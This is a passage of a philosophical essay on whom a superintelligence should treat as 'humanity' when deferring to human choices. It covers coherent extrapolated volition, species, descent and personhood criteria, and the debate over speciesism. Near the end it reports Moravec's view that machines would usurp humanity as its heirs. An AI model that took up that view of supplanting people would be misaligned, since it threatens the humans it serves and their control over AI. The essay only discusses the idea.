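# Species, Descent or Personhood: Who Counts as Human When a Superintelligence Defers to Humanity

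## Whose choices a superintelligence would follow

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Proposals for what such a system should do are of two broad kinds. In one, the system acts on its own or its builders' judgement of what is best. In the other, it defers to others, acting on what they choose or would choose under better conditions. Deference leaves many moral questions to these others, but someone still has to decide who they are. The beings whose choices a superintelligence follows are its constituency, and in the best-known proposal for deference the constituency is humanity.

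People rarely need a definition of "humanity", because almost every creature they meet is clearly human or clearly not. A superintelligence that deferred to humanity would need some rule for the doubtful cases: people so severely disabled that they may have no language or plans, people who might one day alter their bodies and minds past recognition, and people whose minds might one day run partly or wholly on machines.

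### Reasons for deferring

The case for deferring to humanity usually starts from doubt about values. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) distinguishes two ways of settling the norms that an AI system obeys. An "epistocratic" approach takes them from moral theories or recognised experts, and a democratic approach takes them from the people the system affects. Proof that certain norms were correct would be enough to justify building them in, but nobody can supply it, because reasonable people disagree about what is right and about whether there is a single right answer. The democratic approach instead offers a political justification, which is that the norms are legitimate because the people who live under them had a say.

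Steingrüber and Baum think a democratic procedure would not settle the matter, because every such procedure has rules about how people vote or deliberate, and those rules rest on moral assumptions that some of the people affected could reasonably reject. They call this a bootstrapping problem. A rule about who belongs to the electorate seems an especially awkward case, since a vote on it would already need voters.

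In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) holds that whoever happens to program the first superintelligence has no special moral privileges. He asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. Neither he nor the terrorists would want the other side to write in its own creed. The advice each side could give the other is to consult everybody, including people the programmers think are badly mistaken, so he takes that advice himself.

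### Coherent extrapolated volition

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would do what humans would agree in wanting if they knew more and thought better. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, which he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

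Extrapolating a volition means working out, from a detailed model of a person's mind, what the person would want after certain changes. Yudkowsky lists four:

- The person knows more, as in Fred's case.
- The person thinks faster, which he stretches to cover thinking more intelligently.
- The person is closer to who they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it, the extrapolation drops the wish to kill.
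- The person has "grown up farther together" with others, because nobody's views form in a padded cell.

The result may be unusable because it is unpredictable (he calls this spread), self-contradictory (muddle), or so far from the person's present outlook that they could not recognise it as theirs (distance).

The AI then looks for agreement among the results. The 2004 paper says coherence rises with the number of people who share a wish and with how strong and settled the wish is, and falls when others actively disagree. A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Blocking something also takes less agreement than bringing something about. Yudkowsky's example is an 80% chance that a distant future humanity would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow. That may not be a good reason to fill present lives with cheesecake,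 but it probably is a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where humanity wants nothing coherent, the AI is supposed to leave the matter alone or shut down safely. Arbital's later write-up of the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of people who all want to avoid being killed by a rogue AI but never agree on pizza toppings. In that case, a friendly AI should prevent the killing and leave the choice of toppings alone.

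It would be wrong to rely heavily on this to protect minorities. A few pages after setting out the rules on coherence, Yudkowsky partly retracts them. He worries that a permanent requirement of compromise could make the programmers' first design too hard to replace, so he moves the rules into a description of how a good future might run. Elsewhere in the paper he writes freely of a "majority" of extrapolated volitions, and he concedes that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. The proposal favors agreement over majority in spirit, but how firmly that preference would hold in practice is unclear.

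Either way, the outcome depends on who is included, and a small group can sometimes have influence far out of proportion to its size. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a "parliamentary" model for combining conflicting views, in which each party spends a limited stock of influence on what it cares about most. Thomas Cederborg objected to the version in which, if talks fail, one participant chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of participants want a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If every other dictator would bring about heaven, the gamble is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the rest. They would rather get nothing, so the 1% can demand nearly everything in return for a deal. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, and concluded that bargaining must not start from a random dictator. A different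 baseline may remove the threat, but adding or removing a small group won't always have a small effect.

In the 2004 paper, the AI implements the volition of "humankind", by which Yudkowsky means the billions of people alive when the process starts. The later version on Arbital uses "currently existing humans", chiefly because this is a simple boundary that includes everyone with a part in present politics. It includes very young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and people in cryonic storage whose minds are still recoverable. Neither text gives a test for deciding whether a doubtful being is human.

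### "Humanity" in current statements

AI developers use the word "humanity" in much the same way. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the range of human abilities) "benefits all of humanity". This makes humanity the beneficiary but not the principal, the party whose instructions the system carries out. In daily operation, OpenAI's models follow a chain of command that gives priority to users and developers, within set limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the models should behave, also calls human safety and human rights "paramount" to the mission.

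OpenAI's reason for having models follow instructions resembles Yudkowsky's on a smaller scale. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the company trained models to obey only the instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society, it would end up judging morality at a very broad level.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models, expresses the hope that AI models can "embody the best in humanity", but states the company's mission in terms of "the world" making a safe transition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026), the constitution also requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. Shany uses the word too, complaining in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the document underplays its impact on individuals and on "humanity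 as a whole".

None of these statements defines the word. Recent theorists more often ask which humans count than who counts as human. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that the standard definition of AI alignment, getting systems to act on human intentions or values, does not specify "what or whose values" are the target. He treats the choice of principals as a separate source of failure, because a system can have a well-specified goal, be fully open to inspection, and still serve one group at another's expense. But his principals are "relevant human actors" (developers and companies on one side, affected people on the other). Steingrüber and Baum give a say to all people affected by an AI's norms, and use "people" in its ordinary sense without defining it.

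For most of these purposes, the vagueness of "humanity" does little harm. A company can promise not to disempower humanity without deciding who counts in every marginal case. But coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) combines the volitions of individuals, so it has to either include or exclude each candidate.

### Having interests and having a say

Asking whether a being counts can mean asking whether its welfare matters or whether its choices bind the AI. In political theory, a being has political patiency if it has properties that make its interests count in a political decision, and political agency if it can take part in the decision by acting or judging.

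Being affected by a decision is not enough for either patiency or agency. Public decisions affect viruses and rivers, but hardly anyone thinks viruses should vote. One common standard for patiency is consciousness, the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. A stricter standard is autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals and pursue a plan of life. Small children lack autonomy in this sense, so the stricter standard has the ugly consequence of denying them any claim to have their interests considered, as well as a vote. Autonomy seems much more plausible as a condition of agency, which might require that a being can follow rules, or can judge whether the authority behind them is legitimate.

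A six-month-old infant feels hunger and pain, so on the consciousness standard its interests already count. It cannot weigh a policy or form a view of an authority, so it has no political agency. Judged only by its present abilities, the infant has welfare that matters but no choices for an AI to follow. CEV complicates this because it works with what people would choose, and an infant might be given a hypothetical adult self to choose on its behalf. Arbital includes very young children in the constituency, although Yudkowsky raised the problem of what to extrapolate from a mind that young in 2004 and left it open. He expects CEV to give way to direct voting once people are wise enough for their actual decisions to match their volitions, and at that point present ability matters again.

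Arbital allows that other mammals' welfare may matter a great deal, but its proposal leaves out their volitions and counts on humans who care about animals to protect them. Since most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, even a small minority that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. But beings outside the constituency are safe only while enough of its members care about them. The same page considers a case where 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would happily create artificial people and mistreat them, and would enjoy it enough to outweigh the minority's objections. A machine could also have agency without patiency if it reasoned well about law and morality but had no experiences.

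Membership in the group a superintelligence defers to could depend on species or, regardless of species, on features such as consciousness or moral judgement. The species approach includes every human, whatever their abilities, but it has trouble explaining why a biological boundary should matter so much. The property approach can explain why its boundary matters, but any feature demanding enough to exclude animals is likely to exclude some humans too.

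### A list or a rule

The builders of a superintelligence could settle whose choices it follows by listing everyone who passes some test on the day it is activated. They could instead give it a standing rule that decides later cases as they come up. A child born a week after activation would not be on the list, but a standing rule might admit her. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), as Yudkowsky first described it, begins with a list of the people alive at the start and lets their extrapolated volitions extend it afterwards.

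The same test can therefore be harmless for listing the people alive on one date but troublesome as a standing rule, because a rule repeats any mistake with every new case. Even with a list, if a listed person later changes beyond recognition, or dies and leaves a running model of their brain behind, someone has to decide whether that person is still there.

### Three tests and three hard cases

The species test includes every living member of *Homo sapiens* and nobody else. The descent test includes anyone who comes from human parents. The personhood test includes anyone with certain mental capacities, whatever their biology. The species test is a pure species approach, and the personhood test is a property approach. The descent test fits neither label neatly, because it depends on a being's origin.

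The criteria of species, descent and personhood give the same result for nearly everyone now alive, but they may give different results for three groups. The first is people with profound cognitive disability, whose impairment is so severe that they may lack language, the ability to plan or a view of their own future. The second is radically enhanced people, whose bodies, genes or minds have been changed so much that they are far outside the present human range. The third is uploads and merged people, who are no longer wholly biological. An upload is a running computer model of a particular person's brain, meant to carry on that person's mind. A merged person thinks partly with their brain and partly with machines joined to it.

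Even a list made once, at activation, has to include or exclude people with profound cognitive disability, because they are alive today. Whether it also has to address enhanced people, uploads or merged people depends on whether the technologies that create them arrive before the superintelligence. A standing rule would probably have to address all of these groups eventually.

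## Species membership as the test

Biologists could certainly apply the species test to everyone alive today, but the test still raises philosophical questions. Biologists disagree about what a species is, and none of their definitions identifies a feature that all humans share and that might explain why humans in particular should decide the future.

### What biologists mean by a species

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*, biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of the word. The best known, championed by the biologist Ernst Mayr, defines a species as a group of organisms that can breed with one another and produce fertile offspring. This definition describes populations, so a child or an infertile adult still belongs through the population they come from, but its implications for people with heavily altered genes are less clear. Most organisms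 on Earth reproduce asexually, and under Mayr's definition they don't form species at all.

Other definitions start from lineages, which are lines of ancestors and descendants. A phylogenetic definition groups organisms by an ancestry that they alone share, and an ecological one by the distinct niche they occupy. The biologist Kevin de Queiroz tried to reconcile these definitions by arguing that every species is a separately evolving lineage, and that interbreeding or a shared niche is only evidence of where one lineage ends and another begins. His critics reply that biologists can't tell a single lineage from a branch containing several without using the definitions he wanted to reconcile.

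The philosopher Richard Boyd treats a species as a cluster of traits. Dogs tend to have four legs and two eyes because they interbreed, develop in similar ways and face similar pressures, and these mechanisms keep the traits together. No single trait is required, so a three-legged dog is still a dog. But members of a species also differ in stable ways, as males and females do, and the mechanisms vary from place to place. Biologists usually say that ancestry is what unites organisms with different traits and mechanisms.

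Michael Ghiselin and David Hull went further and argued that a species is an individual rather than a kind. Gold is a kind, because any atom with the right structure is gold, wherever and whenever it occurs. An individual is a particular thing with a beginning, an end and a location, like a single animal. The generations of an evolving species have to be causally connected, because natural selection makes a rare trait common only if parents pass it to offspring. On this view, an organism is part of its species in roughly the way that a person is part of a family. A neighbor's son doesn't belong to the family just because he looks exactly like one of its children, and a creature on another planet that matched humans gene for gene would not belong to *Homo sapiens*.

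An essence of humanity, in the traditional sense, would be a feature that every human who ever lives has and no other organism ever has. Such a feature is possible but very unlikely. A mutation can remove almost any trait from a child, related species inherit similar genes, and unrelated ones evolve similar solutions (pandas and primates both have opposable thumbs). Rationality, sociability and moral judgement also fail, because a human can be born without them. Hull added that new species usually form gradually, so there is no exact point where one ends and the next begins.

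The philosopher Michael Devitt has tried to revive the idea that species have essences. He objects that saying someone is human because they can breed with other humans doesn't explain what makes those others human. His critics answer that an organism could have belonged to its species with a different internal makeup, but not with a different lineage. Some philosophers therefore treat descent from a particular ancestor as the essence. That would settle who is in the species, but it wouldn't explain why humans typically reason or speak, which are the traits people tend to cite when they say that humans matter.

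The disagreement over how to define a species makes very little difference to a list of people alive today. Living humans are one interbreeding population, one lineage and one cluster of traits, and the other hominid species that would have been hard cases are extinct. The disagreement would matter more for a standing rule, which might have to be applied to a lineage that was slowly dividing.

### Why the test needs the words "living organism"

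Being alive and human is not enough to qualify something for the constituency. In 1951 doctors took cells from a tumour in an American woman, Henrietta Lacks, and laboratories still grow the descendants of those cells. They are living human cells with an unbroken human ancestry. A rule that admitted anything living and human would include every flask of them, and every donated kidney awaiting transplant.

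Requiring a whole organism excludes cultured human cells and kidneys. *What is an individual* describes the general notion of an organism as something independent of its surroundings, with interacting parts whose relations would be damaged if it were divided. A cell culture doesn't fit because technicians regularly split one into two and both go on growing, and a kidney doesn't fit because it can't survive on its own. Independence should not be taken too strictly, though, because newborns and patients on ventilators also depend on their surroundings.

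Shared genes would be a poor substitute for this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* describes how biologists in the early 1990s identified a fungus in Michigan as a single organism because samples from a large area were genetically so alike. By that reasoning, identical twins would count as one person and have one say between them.

Human embryos are harder to classify. An embryo a few days old is alive, belongs to the human lineage and develops as a unit, so the species test seems to include it, even if it is frozen in a fertility clinic. But it can still split into healthy twins, so it is doubtful that it is an individual yet. In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death, the British philosopher Bernard Williams accepts that "human being" means an animal of our species, but denies that a fertilized egg is such an animal yet, just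 as a cow embryo is not yet a cow. He recalls Jonathan Glover's remark that a man promised a chicken dinner could complain if his hosts served him an omelette made of fertilized eggs. This answer is sensible, but it doesn't specify when an embryo becomes an animal of the species, which the builders of a superintelligence would need to know.

The species test clearly includes people who are permanently unconscious. A patient in a persistent vegetative state breathes, digests food and heals, and is therefore a living member of the species, even if they never have another experience. Whether a brain-dead patient on a ventilator is also a living organism is disputed. CEV works from a model of a person's mind, and there might be nothing to model in a permanently unconscious patient. Including them would then be more a way of showing respect than of giving them influence.

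### Loyalty to the species

If species membership is only a matter of ancestry, why should it carry any moral weight? Williams gives the best answer I know of from within ordinary moral thought, without claiming that humans are special.

Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant, though religious thinkers once believed that humanity had a definite importance in the scheme of things. People who favor humans don't need such a point of view, because their attitude can simply express that humans are "more important to us". This attitude is common in ordinary life, as when rescuers hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building and send help for that reason alone. If they had to rely on some other property, such as self-awareness, they would have to ask whether each person had it.

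Williams tests the idea on an imagined invasion by benevolent, reasonable aliens who have run peaceful societies for much longer than humans have. The aliens find that strong attachment to one's own species causes instability, so they propose to painlessly remove this attachment from humans, along with some human cultural peculiarities. Some people collaborate and others resist. The resisters appeal to loyalty to the species, a concept Williams thinks everybody already has, though people rarely need to spell it out because no other creature on Earth can argue back. He then supposes that the aliens conclude, wisely and without malice, that the universe would be better off without humans. Someone who had given up every special attachment to humanity would have trouble objecting. Williams writes that the only question left at that point seems to be "Which side are you on?"

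He was not writing about AI, but his aliens closely resemble a superintelligence that acts on its own judgement of what is best. Anyone who shares his reaction to them has a reason to want a superintelligence to defer to humans, even if its judgement is better than theirs.

Williams acknowledges that loyalty to humans is open to criticism, comparing it to ethnic and cultural loyalties, which have often come with lies and violence. This loyalty also supports only half of the species test, because it is a reason to include every human but not obviously a reason to exclude everyone else. Williams warns that anyone who met his aliens and asked only how humans should treat them would have badly underestimated the problem. The abstract of *Slandering Speciesism* argues more generally that people have thought being human is enough for full moral status, but nobody has thought it necessary, and that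 audiences easily accept the crowd in a *Star Wars* cantina as their moral equals.

### Singer's charge of speciesism

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that favoring humans as such is a prejudice. He took the word "speciesism" from Richard Ryder, and *Science and Speciesism* quotes his 1975 definition of it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" toward the interests of one's own species and against those of others. His argument starts from human equality. People differ in intelligence, strength and moral capacity, so a claim that they have equal abilities would be false. Singer concludes that equality is an ideal about how people should treat one another. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes him calling it "a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact", and names Williams among the philosophers who support him on equality between humans.

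Singer says the ideal requires equal consideration of interests, so a given amount of pain counts the same whoever feels it. He draws on Jeremy Bentham's rule that each should count for one, and on Henry Sidgwick's claim that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view "of the Universe". Sidgwick apologized for the phrase, and Williams would say he was right to, because nobody occupies that point of view.

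Utilitarians often appeal to an ideal observer rather than the universe's point of view. This imagined judge knows everything and is equally moved by all suffering. Williams replies that a mind that really took on all the world's suffering would find it unendurable, and that anyone guided by it would want to destroy the planet. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) reports that Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu both object that a utilitarian observer would count happiness as well. Grau defends Williams by arguing that no sane being who felt all that pain would find the pleasures much consolation. This seems to me the weakest part of the defence, because it assumes the observer has roughly human feelings, and because Singer can drop the observer and still hold that similar pains deserve similar concern.

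Singer thinks "she's human" is no better a reason for giving someone's interests extra weight than "he's white" is for giving a man a job. Williams answers that racism and sexism have worked differently in practice from favoring humans. When challenged, racists and sexists seldom relied on race or sex alone. They made false claims about the intellectual or moral weakness of the people they excluded. People who favor humans do so openly, in talk of human rights for example, and don't seem to rely on any further claim that could turn out to be a pretext. Williams concedes that this doesn't prove the attitude innocent, and that a critic could take it as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes. Savulescu, as Grau reports, adds that the difference is an accident of history, because a racist could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no excuse. Grau replies that an attitude can be contingent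 and still be fundamental to how people think.

Some critics of the comparison are less attached to humanity than Williams. Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, says he long found Singer's charge compelling but now thinks Singer fails to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice. Singer responds in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* that Kagan has misconstrued the argument.

Finally, Singer considers people who appeal to some ability instead of species. Cora Diamond's *Eating Meat and Eating People* summarizes his and Tom Regan's reply: anyone who justifies the treatment of animals by their inability to speak must be ready to treat humans who can't speak the same way. In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), Singer accepts this consequence and proposes replacing the equal value of human life with a graduated scale that covers animals and humans alike. This argument doesn't affect Williams's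 position, because he never based the importance of humans on their abilities. He asks why self-awareness or rationality should count as a morally relevant property when being human doesn't. If the reason is that people value those properties, they value humanity too.

Savulescu answers that pain is bad whether or not anyone cares about it, and that facts of this sort, unlike facts about species, give everyone a reason to act. Grau points out that if such reasons exist, there could also be one for humans to care about humanity. The dispute is then about whether reasons depend on what people are already disposed to care about, and choosing a constituency is unlikely to settle that. The university course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* contain a simpler objection. A critic of human privilege doesn't need a cosmic point of view either, because humans can also judge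 from their own point of view that they are not more important. This objection seems right. Williams shows that favoring humans is a coherent attitude and not a relic of religion, but other humans can still argue that it is a bad one.

Singer's principle is about interests, though, while the species test determines whose choices a superintelligence follows. A superintelligence that followed only human choices could still weigh a pig's pain equally with a person's, if humans chose that. Limiting the decision to humans would then be speciesist, but the weighing of suffering would not be.

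### The arbitrary boundary and the ordinary concept

Savulescu most often objects that species membership is arbitrary. He says being human is just a matter of being able to interbreed or having a certain chromosomal structure, and that neither fact has moral significance. He imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. Most people would probably not be much bothered, and he concludes that species was never what they cared about.

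Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, not the biological species. The everyday idea is older than genetics and already carries moral meaning, and the silicon neighbors would plainly fall under it. Grau has a good case about ordinary thought, but his answer causes trouble for the species test, which gets its moral appeal from the everyday idea and its precision from the biological one. A superintelligence instructed to defer to *Homo sapiens* would exclude half the population in Savulescu's story. If its builders instead tell it to defer to human beings in the everyday sense, it will include the neighbors, but biologists can no longer say where the boundary lies.

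### Belonging to a rational kind

Some defenders of the species test, including the philosopher Carl Cohen, think that abilities matter but that individuals don't have to possess them. On this view, humans have their special status because they belong to a kind of being that can reason and make moral judgements. Infants and adults with severe brain injuries belong to that kind, so they have the same status as anyone else. Singer's argument about humans who can't speak therefore doesn't work against this view, which doesn't require individuals to speak.

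The argument has intuitive support. Grau mentions Elizabeth Anderson's observation that a child has a right to learn language, while even the smartest chimpanzee, who could learn some, does not. The two have different claims despite sharing an ability, and the obvious difference between them is that language is a normal part of a human life, so a child who never learns to speak has missed something that a chimpanzee has not.

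Biology supports this view less than its defenders might hope. The human species has no essence, so rationality is at most one of Boyd's clustered traits, common among humans but not universal. Defenders therefore need a moral principle that a group's typical traits determine the standing of members who lack them. People reject that principle in most other settings. For example, having relatives who fly well doesn't qualify someone for a pilot's licence. Defenders can plausibly answer that basic standing, unlike a licence, shouldn't depend on performance. But that answer makes the rationality of the kind look less important than the decision not to test anyone.

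Kagan suspects that most people who seem to favor their species really believe that what counts is whether an individual is a person or could have been one, a view he calls modal personism. He isn't confident that anyone can defend it adequately.

### An obvious line to agree on

Arbital's case for basing CEV on "existing humans" is mostly about how people who distrust one another could agree on what a superintelligence should do, with little about what is special about humans. Each person would like it to follow their own extrapolated volition, but nobody has an argument for this that would persuade the others. The page calls including everyone a Schelling point, meaning an option that people settle on because it stands out.

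To the question of why other mammals are left out, the page offers three replies:

- Caring about mammals may turn out to be a mistake. If it isn't, extrapolated humans will discover that and act on it, whereas building mammals in from the start could make an error permanent.
- Extrapolated animals might want appalling things. The page imagines them outvoting humans and choosing to become god-emperors who rule over other suffering animals.
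- Not everyone cares about animals, and building mammals in would mean siding with the people who do. Others could think that unfair, and it might start a fight over the world.

The page admits that its arguments against including other mammals, that doing so might be a mistake and that their volitions might contain horrors, would equally justify the programmers in extrapolating only themselves and leaving out other people. The case for including all humans but not other mammals therefore rests on avoiding a fight. Other mammals don't sponsor the project or decide whether it goes ahead, and they won't be angry with people who try to take over the world.

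Much the same applies to intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe. Some might have volitions as alien as those of a parasitic wasp, and they aren't here to withdraw their support. The dead are harder to exclude, because their volitions would be familiar and some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to the field. The page chooses "people who are still alive" for its simplicity and remarks that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". Humans who want him included can decide that later.

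If only those with the power to protest counted, infants and uncontacted tribes would be excluded too. The Arbital page includes them for other reasons: ignoring the powerless living seems worse than ignoring the dead, they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and the boundary stays simple. Chimpanzees will also be present in that future, so presence alone can't justify including only humans. The argument seems to rest mostly on simplicity, which has another advantage the page doesn't mention. Because species membership requires no test of reasoning, nobody can set a pass mark to exclude their opponents.

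Starting with a narrow group also makes some mistakes easier to correct, because humans can later admit others but might find it hard to remove beings who already have a say. But the correction depends entirely on the people already in the group, which is one reason some proposals, such as Adrià Moret's, include all sentient beings from the start.

A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that existing humans are an especially obvious group, and lists five people with different proposals. Alice wants equal weight for each living person, and Bob wants it for every creature whose volition can plausibly be extrapolated. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow present influence. Dennis would include all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count future generations. The commenter thinks none of these stands out enough to end the argument. If the aim is to avoid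 conflict, the natural approach would be to give each party enough influence that it has no reason to defect, but equal weight gives almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved a reason to defect.

Growth might ease the problem, since a superintelligence could make everyone rich enough to live a happy, normal life. But many people also have wishes about what the whole world should be like, and the commenter points out that those wishes compete for resources no matter how plentiful resources are. Someone replying on the page refers the commenter to its sections on selfish majorities and on why to include everyone, but doubts that the commenter will find them satisfying.

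The objection is stronger against equal weight than against the choice of members. Alice and Carol disagree about how much each living person should count, but not about who is a candidate. Bob, Dennis and Evelyn want to add the dead, the unborn or other creatures, but their proposals don't require removing the living. Existing humans are therefore a fairly natural minimum. That doesn't justify stopping there, and Bob, Dennis and Evelyn each have a reasonable complaint about doing so.

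## Human descent as the test

The species test and the descent test agree on nearly everyone alive today, but each could include someone the other excludes. If somebody rewrote an embryo's DNA heavily enough, the child might fall outside the species on some definitions but would still have a human mother and father. If a laboratory assembled a person from chemicals, using an ordinary human genome, that person would have a human body but no parents.

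### The tie of birth

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that acting rightly means following principles that nobody could reasonably reject. This suits beings who can weigh reasons, but some humans will never be able to. Scanlon answers that being "of human born" is a strong reason to give them the same status as other humans, because they are the children of people to whom everyone already owes justification. He denies that acting on this tie is a prejudice. Animals lack the tie, but Scanlon thinks their pain still gives people a reason to help them. He considers ignoring that pain a moral fault, though a separate one from failing to justify oneself to someone.

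Scanlon uses birth to repair a theory that otherwise depends on mental capacities. The German philosopher Robert Spaemann relies on birth much more heavily in *Begotten, Not Made* (2006). He was answering Julian Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher and government minister who had tied human dignity to the capacity for self-respect. Spaemann objects that a one-year-old, a severely disabled person and anyone asleep would fail this condition. He thinks that honoring only those who are exercising a capacity respects the capacity and ignores whoever has it.

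He then considers how people use the word "I". They say "I was born on such a date", and children ask their mothers what it was like when they were in the womb. Nobody is conscious of being an "I" in the womb, so the word must refer to the living being who later learned to say it, and who learned only because other people first said "you". Someone whose disability prevents them from ever saying "I" is still a son or daughter, perhaps a brother or sister, and through those relatives belongs to the human family. Spaemann concludes that the only admissible criterion of human personhood is "belonging biologically to the human family".

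The argument about "I" is good evidence that a person can exist before they are self-conscious, but it reasons backward from someone who did become self-conscious. For someone who never does, the family relation is the only support left for the claim that they are a person.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, had already used the phrase, recognizing the equal rights of "all members of the human family" in its opening words. The Declaration doesn't define this family or mention parentage as a condition of membership. Still, the word "family" suits the descent test, because children belong to a family without having to qualify, and people who fall ill remain members.

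Neither Scanlon nor Spaemann gives much reason to exclude beings who lack the tie of human birth. According to a description of Spaemann's book *Persons* on Schweitzer Online, he concludes that all humans are persons, "and perhaps all porpoises, too!" A descent test for membership in a constituency goes further, because it makes human birth necessary as well as sufficient.

### A founding set and a way to join

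"Whoever comes from human parents" can't be the whole rule. The parents have to be human too, and so do their parents, and eventually the chain reaches ancestors whom nobody would call human. The rule therefore needs a starting point, and one way to write it is in two parts:

- **Founding set:** every human being alive on a chosen date is a member.
- **Joining condition:** anyone with at least one parent who is a member is also a member.

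In symbols, let M₀ be the founding set, and let Mₙ₊₁ be Mₙ together with every being who has a parent in Mₙ. The members are the beings who appear in at least one Mₙ.

The first part of the test, which defines the founders, borrows from the species test or from the everyday idea of a human being, and the date the builders choose matters a great deal. If the founders were the last common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees, chimpanzees would be members. If the founders are the people alive on the day a superintelligence starts, a child later born from a frozen embryo would have no parent in the founding set if both genetic parents had died the year before. The obvious fix is to count the dead as founders for tracing descent, without giving them a say.

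The second part could require one human parent or two. If a human and a chimpanzee could have a child, the one-parent rule would count that child as human. If the child and each later descendant had children only with chimpanzees, the tenth generation would still count, though only about 1/1,024 of its ancestry would come from the original human. A two-parent rule would exclude the first hybrid, but it would also exclude people who are human in almost every respect. A person has up to 1,024 ancestors ten generations back, and a single nonhuman ancestor among them would disqualify all of that ancestor's descendants.

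The stricter rule also needs careful wording. "Two parents who are members" excludes a child who has only one parent. "All of whose parents are members" avoids this, but it also includes anything with no parents, such as a stone. A workable version would have to require that a being have at least one parent and that all its parents be members.

Both versions depend on what makes someone a parent, which could be genes, pregnancy or bringing up the child. Upbringing alone seems too easy to satisfy, because a couple could adopt a chimpanzee or a chatbot and give it a say in the future. Pregnancy would work for everyone alive today. According to Asterisk's *Artificial Wombs When*, research on artificial wombs is so far limited to continuing the gestation of extremely premature infants, born between 22 and 28 weeks, so even these children have spent months inside a woman's body. But a machine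 that replaced pregnancy completely would leave some children without a parent in this sense. And if a woman carried an embryo of another species, the pregnancy alone would make it a member of humanity. Genetic parentage therefore looks like the safest main criterion, perhaps with pregnancy as a second way to qualify in doubtful cases.

### Children with unusual origins

An edited embryo is the easiest case, because the child still has two parents, the people who supplied the egg and sperm. Spaemann strongly opposes the systematic improvement of children because he thinks it would let one generation dominate the next and would destroy "the shared naturalness of our genesis", but his objection is to the planners, and their children would still be sons and daughters. The stricter rule has one difficulty even here. If an editor inserts a jellyfish gene, its defenders have to say that supplying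 one gene doesn't make the jellyfish a parent, and how many genes would.

Whether a human clone has one parent or two depends on how parents are counted. To make a clone, a technician would put the nucleus of someone's body cell into a donated egg whose own nucleus had been removed. Genetically, the clone would be a younger twin of the person who gave the cell, so the clone's parents would be that person's mother and father. If the cell donor is instead counted as the only parent, a rule that requires two parents excludes the clone. The one-parent rule includes the clone on either count. Spaemann objects to cloning partly because he thinks, following the philosopher Hans Jonas, that humans have a right not to grow up facing a twin who is already 30 or 60. That objection only makes sense if the clone is a human being with rights.

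Children from laboratory-grown eggs and sperm would also count as human by descent. A body normally shuffles the DNA that the parent inherited when it makes eggs or sperm, which is why siblings differ. In the Francis Crick Institute's *Rethinking sex, artificial wombs and how to up your sperm count* (2026), a speaker explains that the result of one technique for making these cells from skin would be "effectively 50% clone" of the parent who gave the skin. The loss of variety may be a good reason not to use the technique, but it doesn't affect parentage. If one person someday supplied both the egg and the sperm, the child would have a single genetic parent, and would pass a test that requires having no outside parent but fail one that requires two parents.

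A human built from synthetic DNA is a much harder case, though nobody has made one. If scientists placed a manufactured genome in a donated egg and a woman carried the embryo, the egg donor or the woman might count as a parent. If they manufactured the whole cell and grew it in a machine, there would be no egg donor or birth mother. A woman made this way could have the same body, mind and language as her neighbors and still fail the test. She would count as human, as a founder, if she was alive on the chosen date and the builders regarded her as human. If she came into existence a week later, she would not count, and neither would any children she had with another person like her.

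Someone might reply that she does have parents, because her designers must have copied the genome from somewhere. Suppose they read one man's DNA into a computer, transmitted the file and rebuilt the sequence on another continent. All her genes would be copies of his, though she would receive no molecule from his body. It seems reasonable to call that a form of inheritance. But if copied information is enough to make someone a descendant, it becomes harder to explain why only genetic information should count.

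### Whether AI systems are descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that humanity's heirs would be machines. His book *Mind Children* (1988) describes a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec expected robots to take over the development of human culture, including the building of better robots, "without us, and without the genes that built us". He presents this as the inheritance moving from DNA to culture stored in machines.

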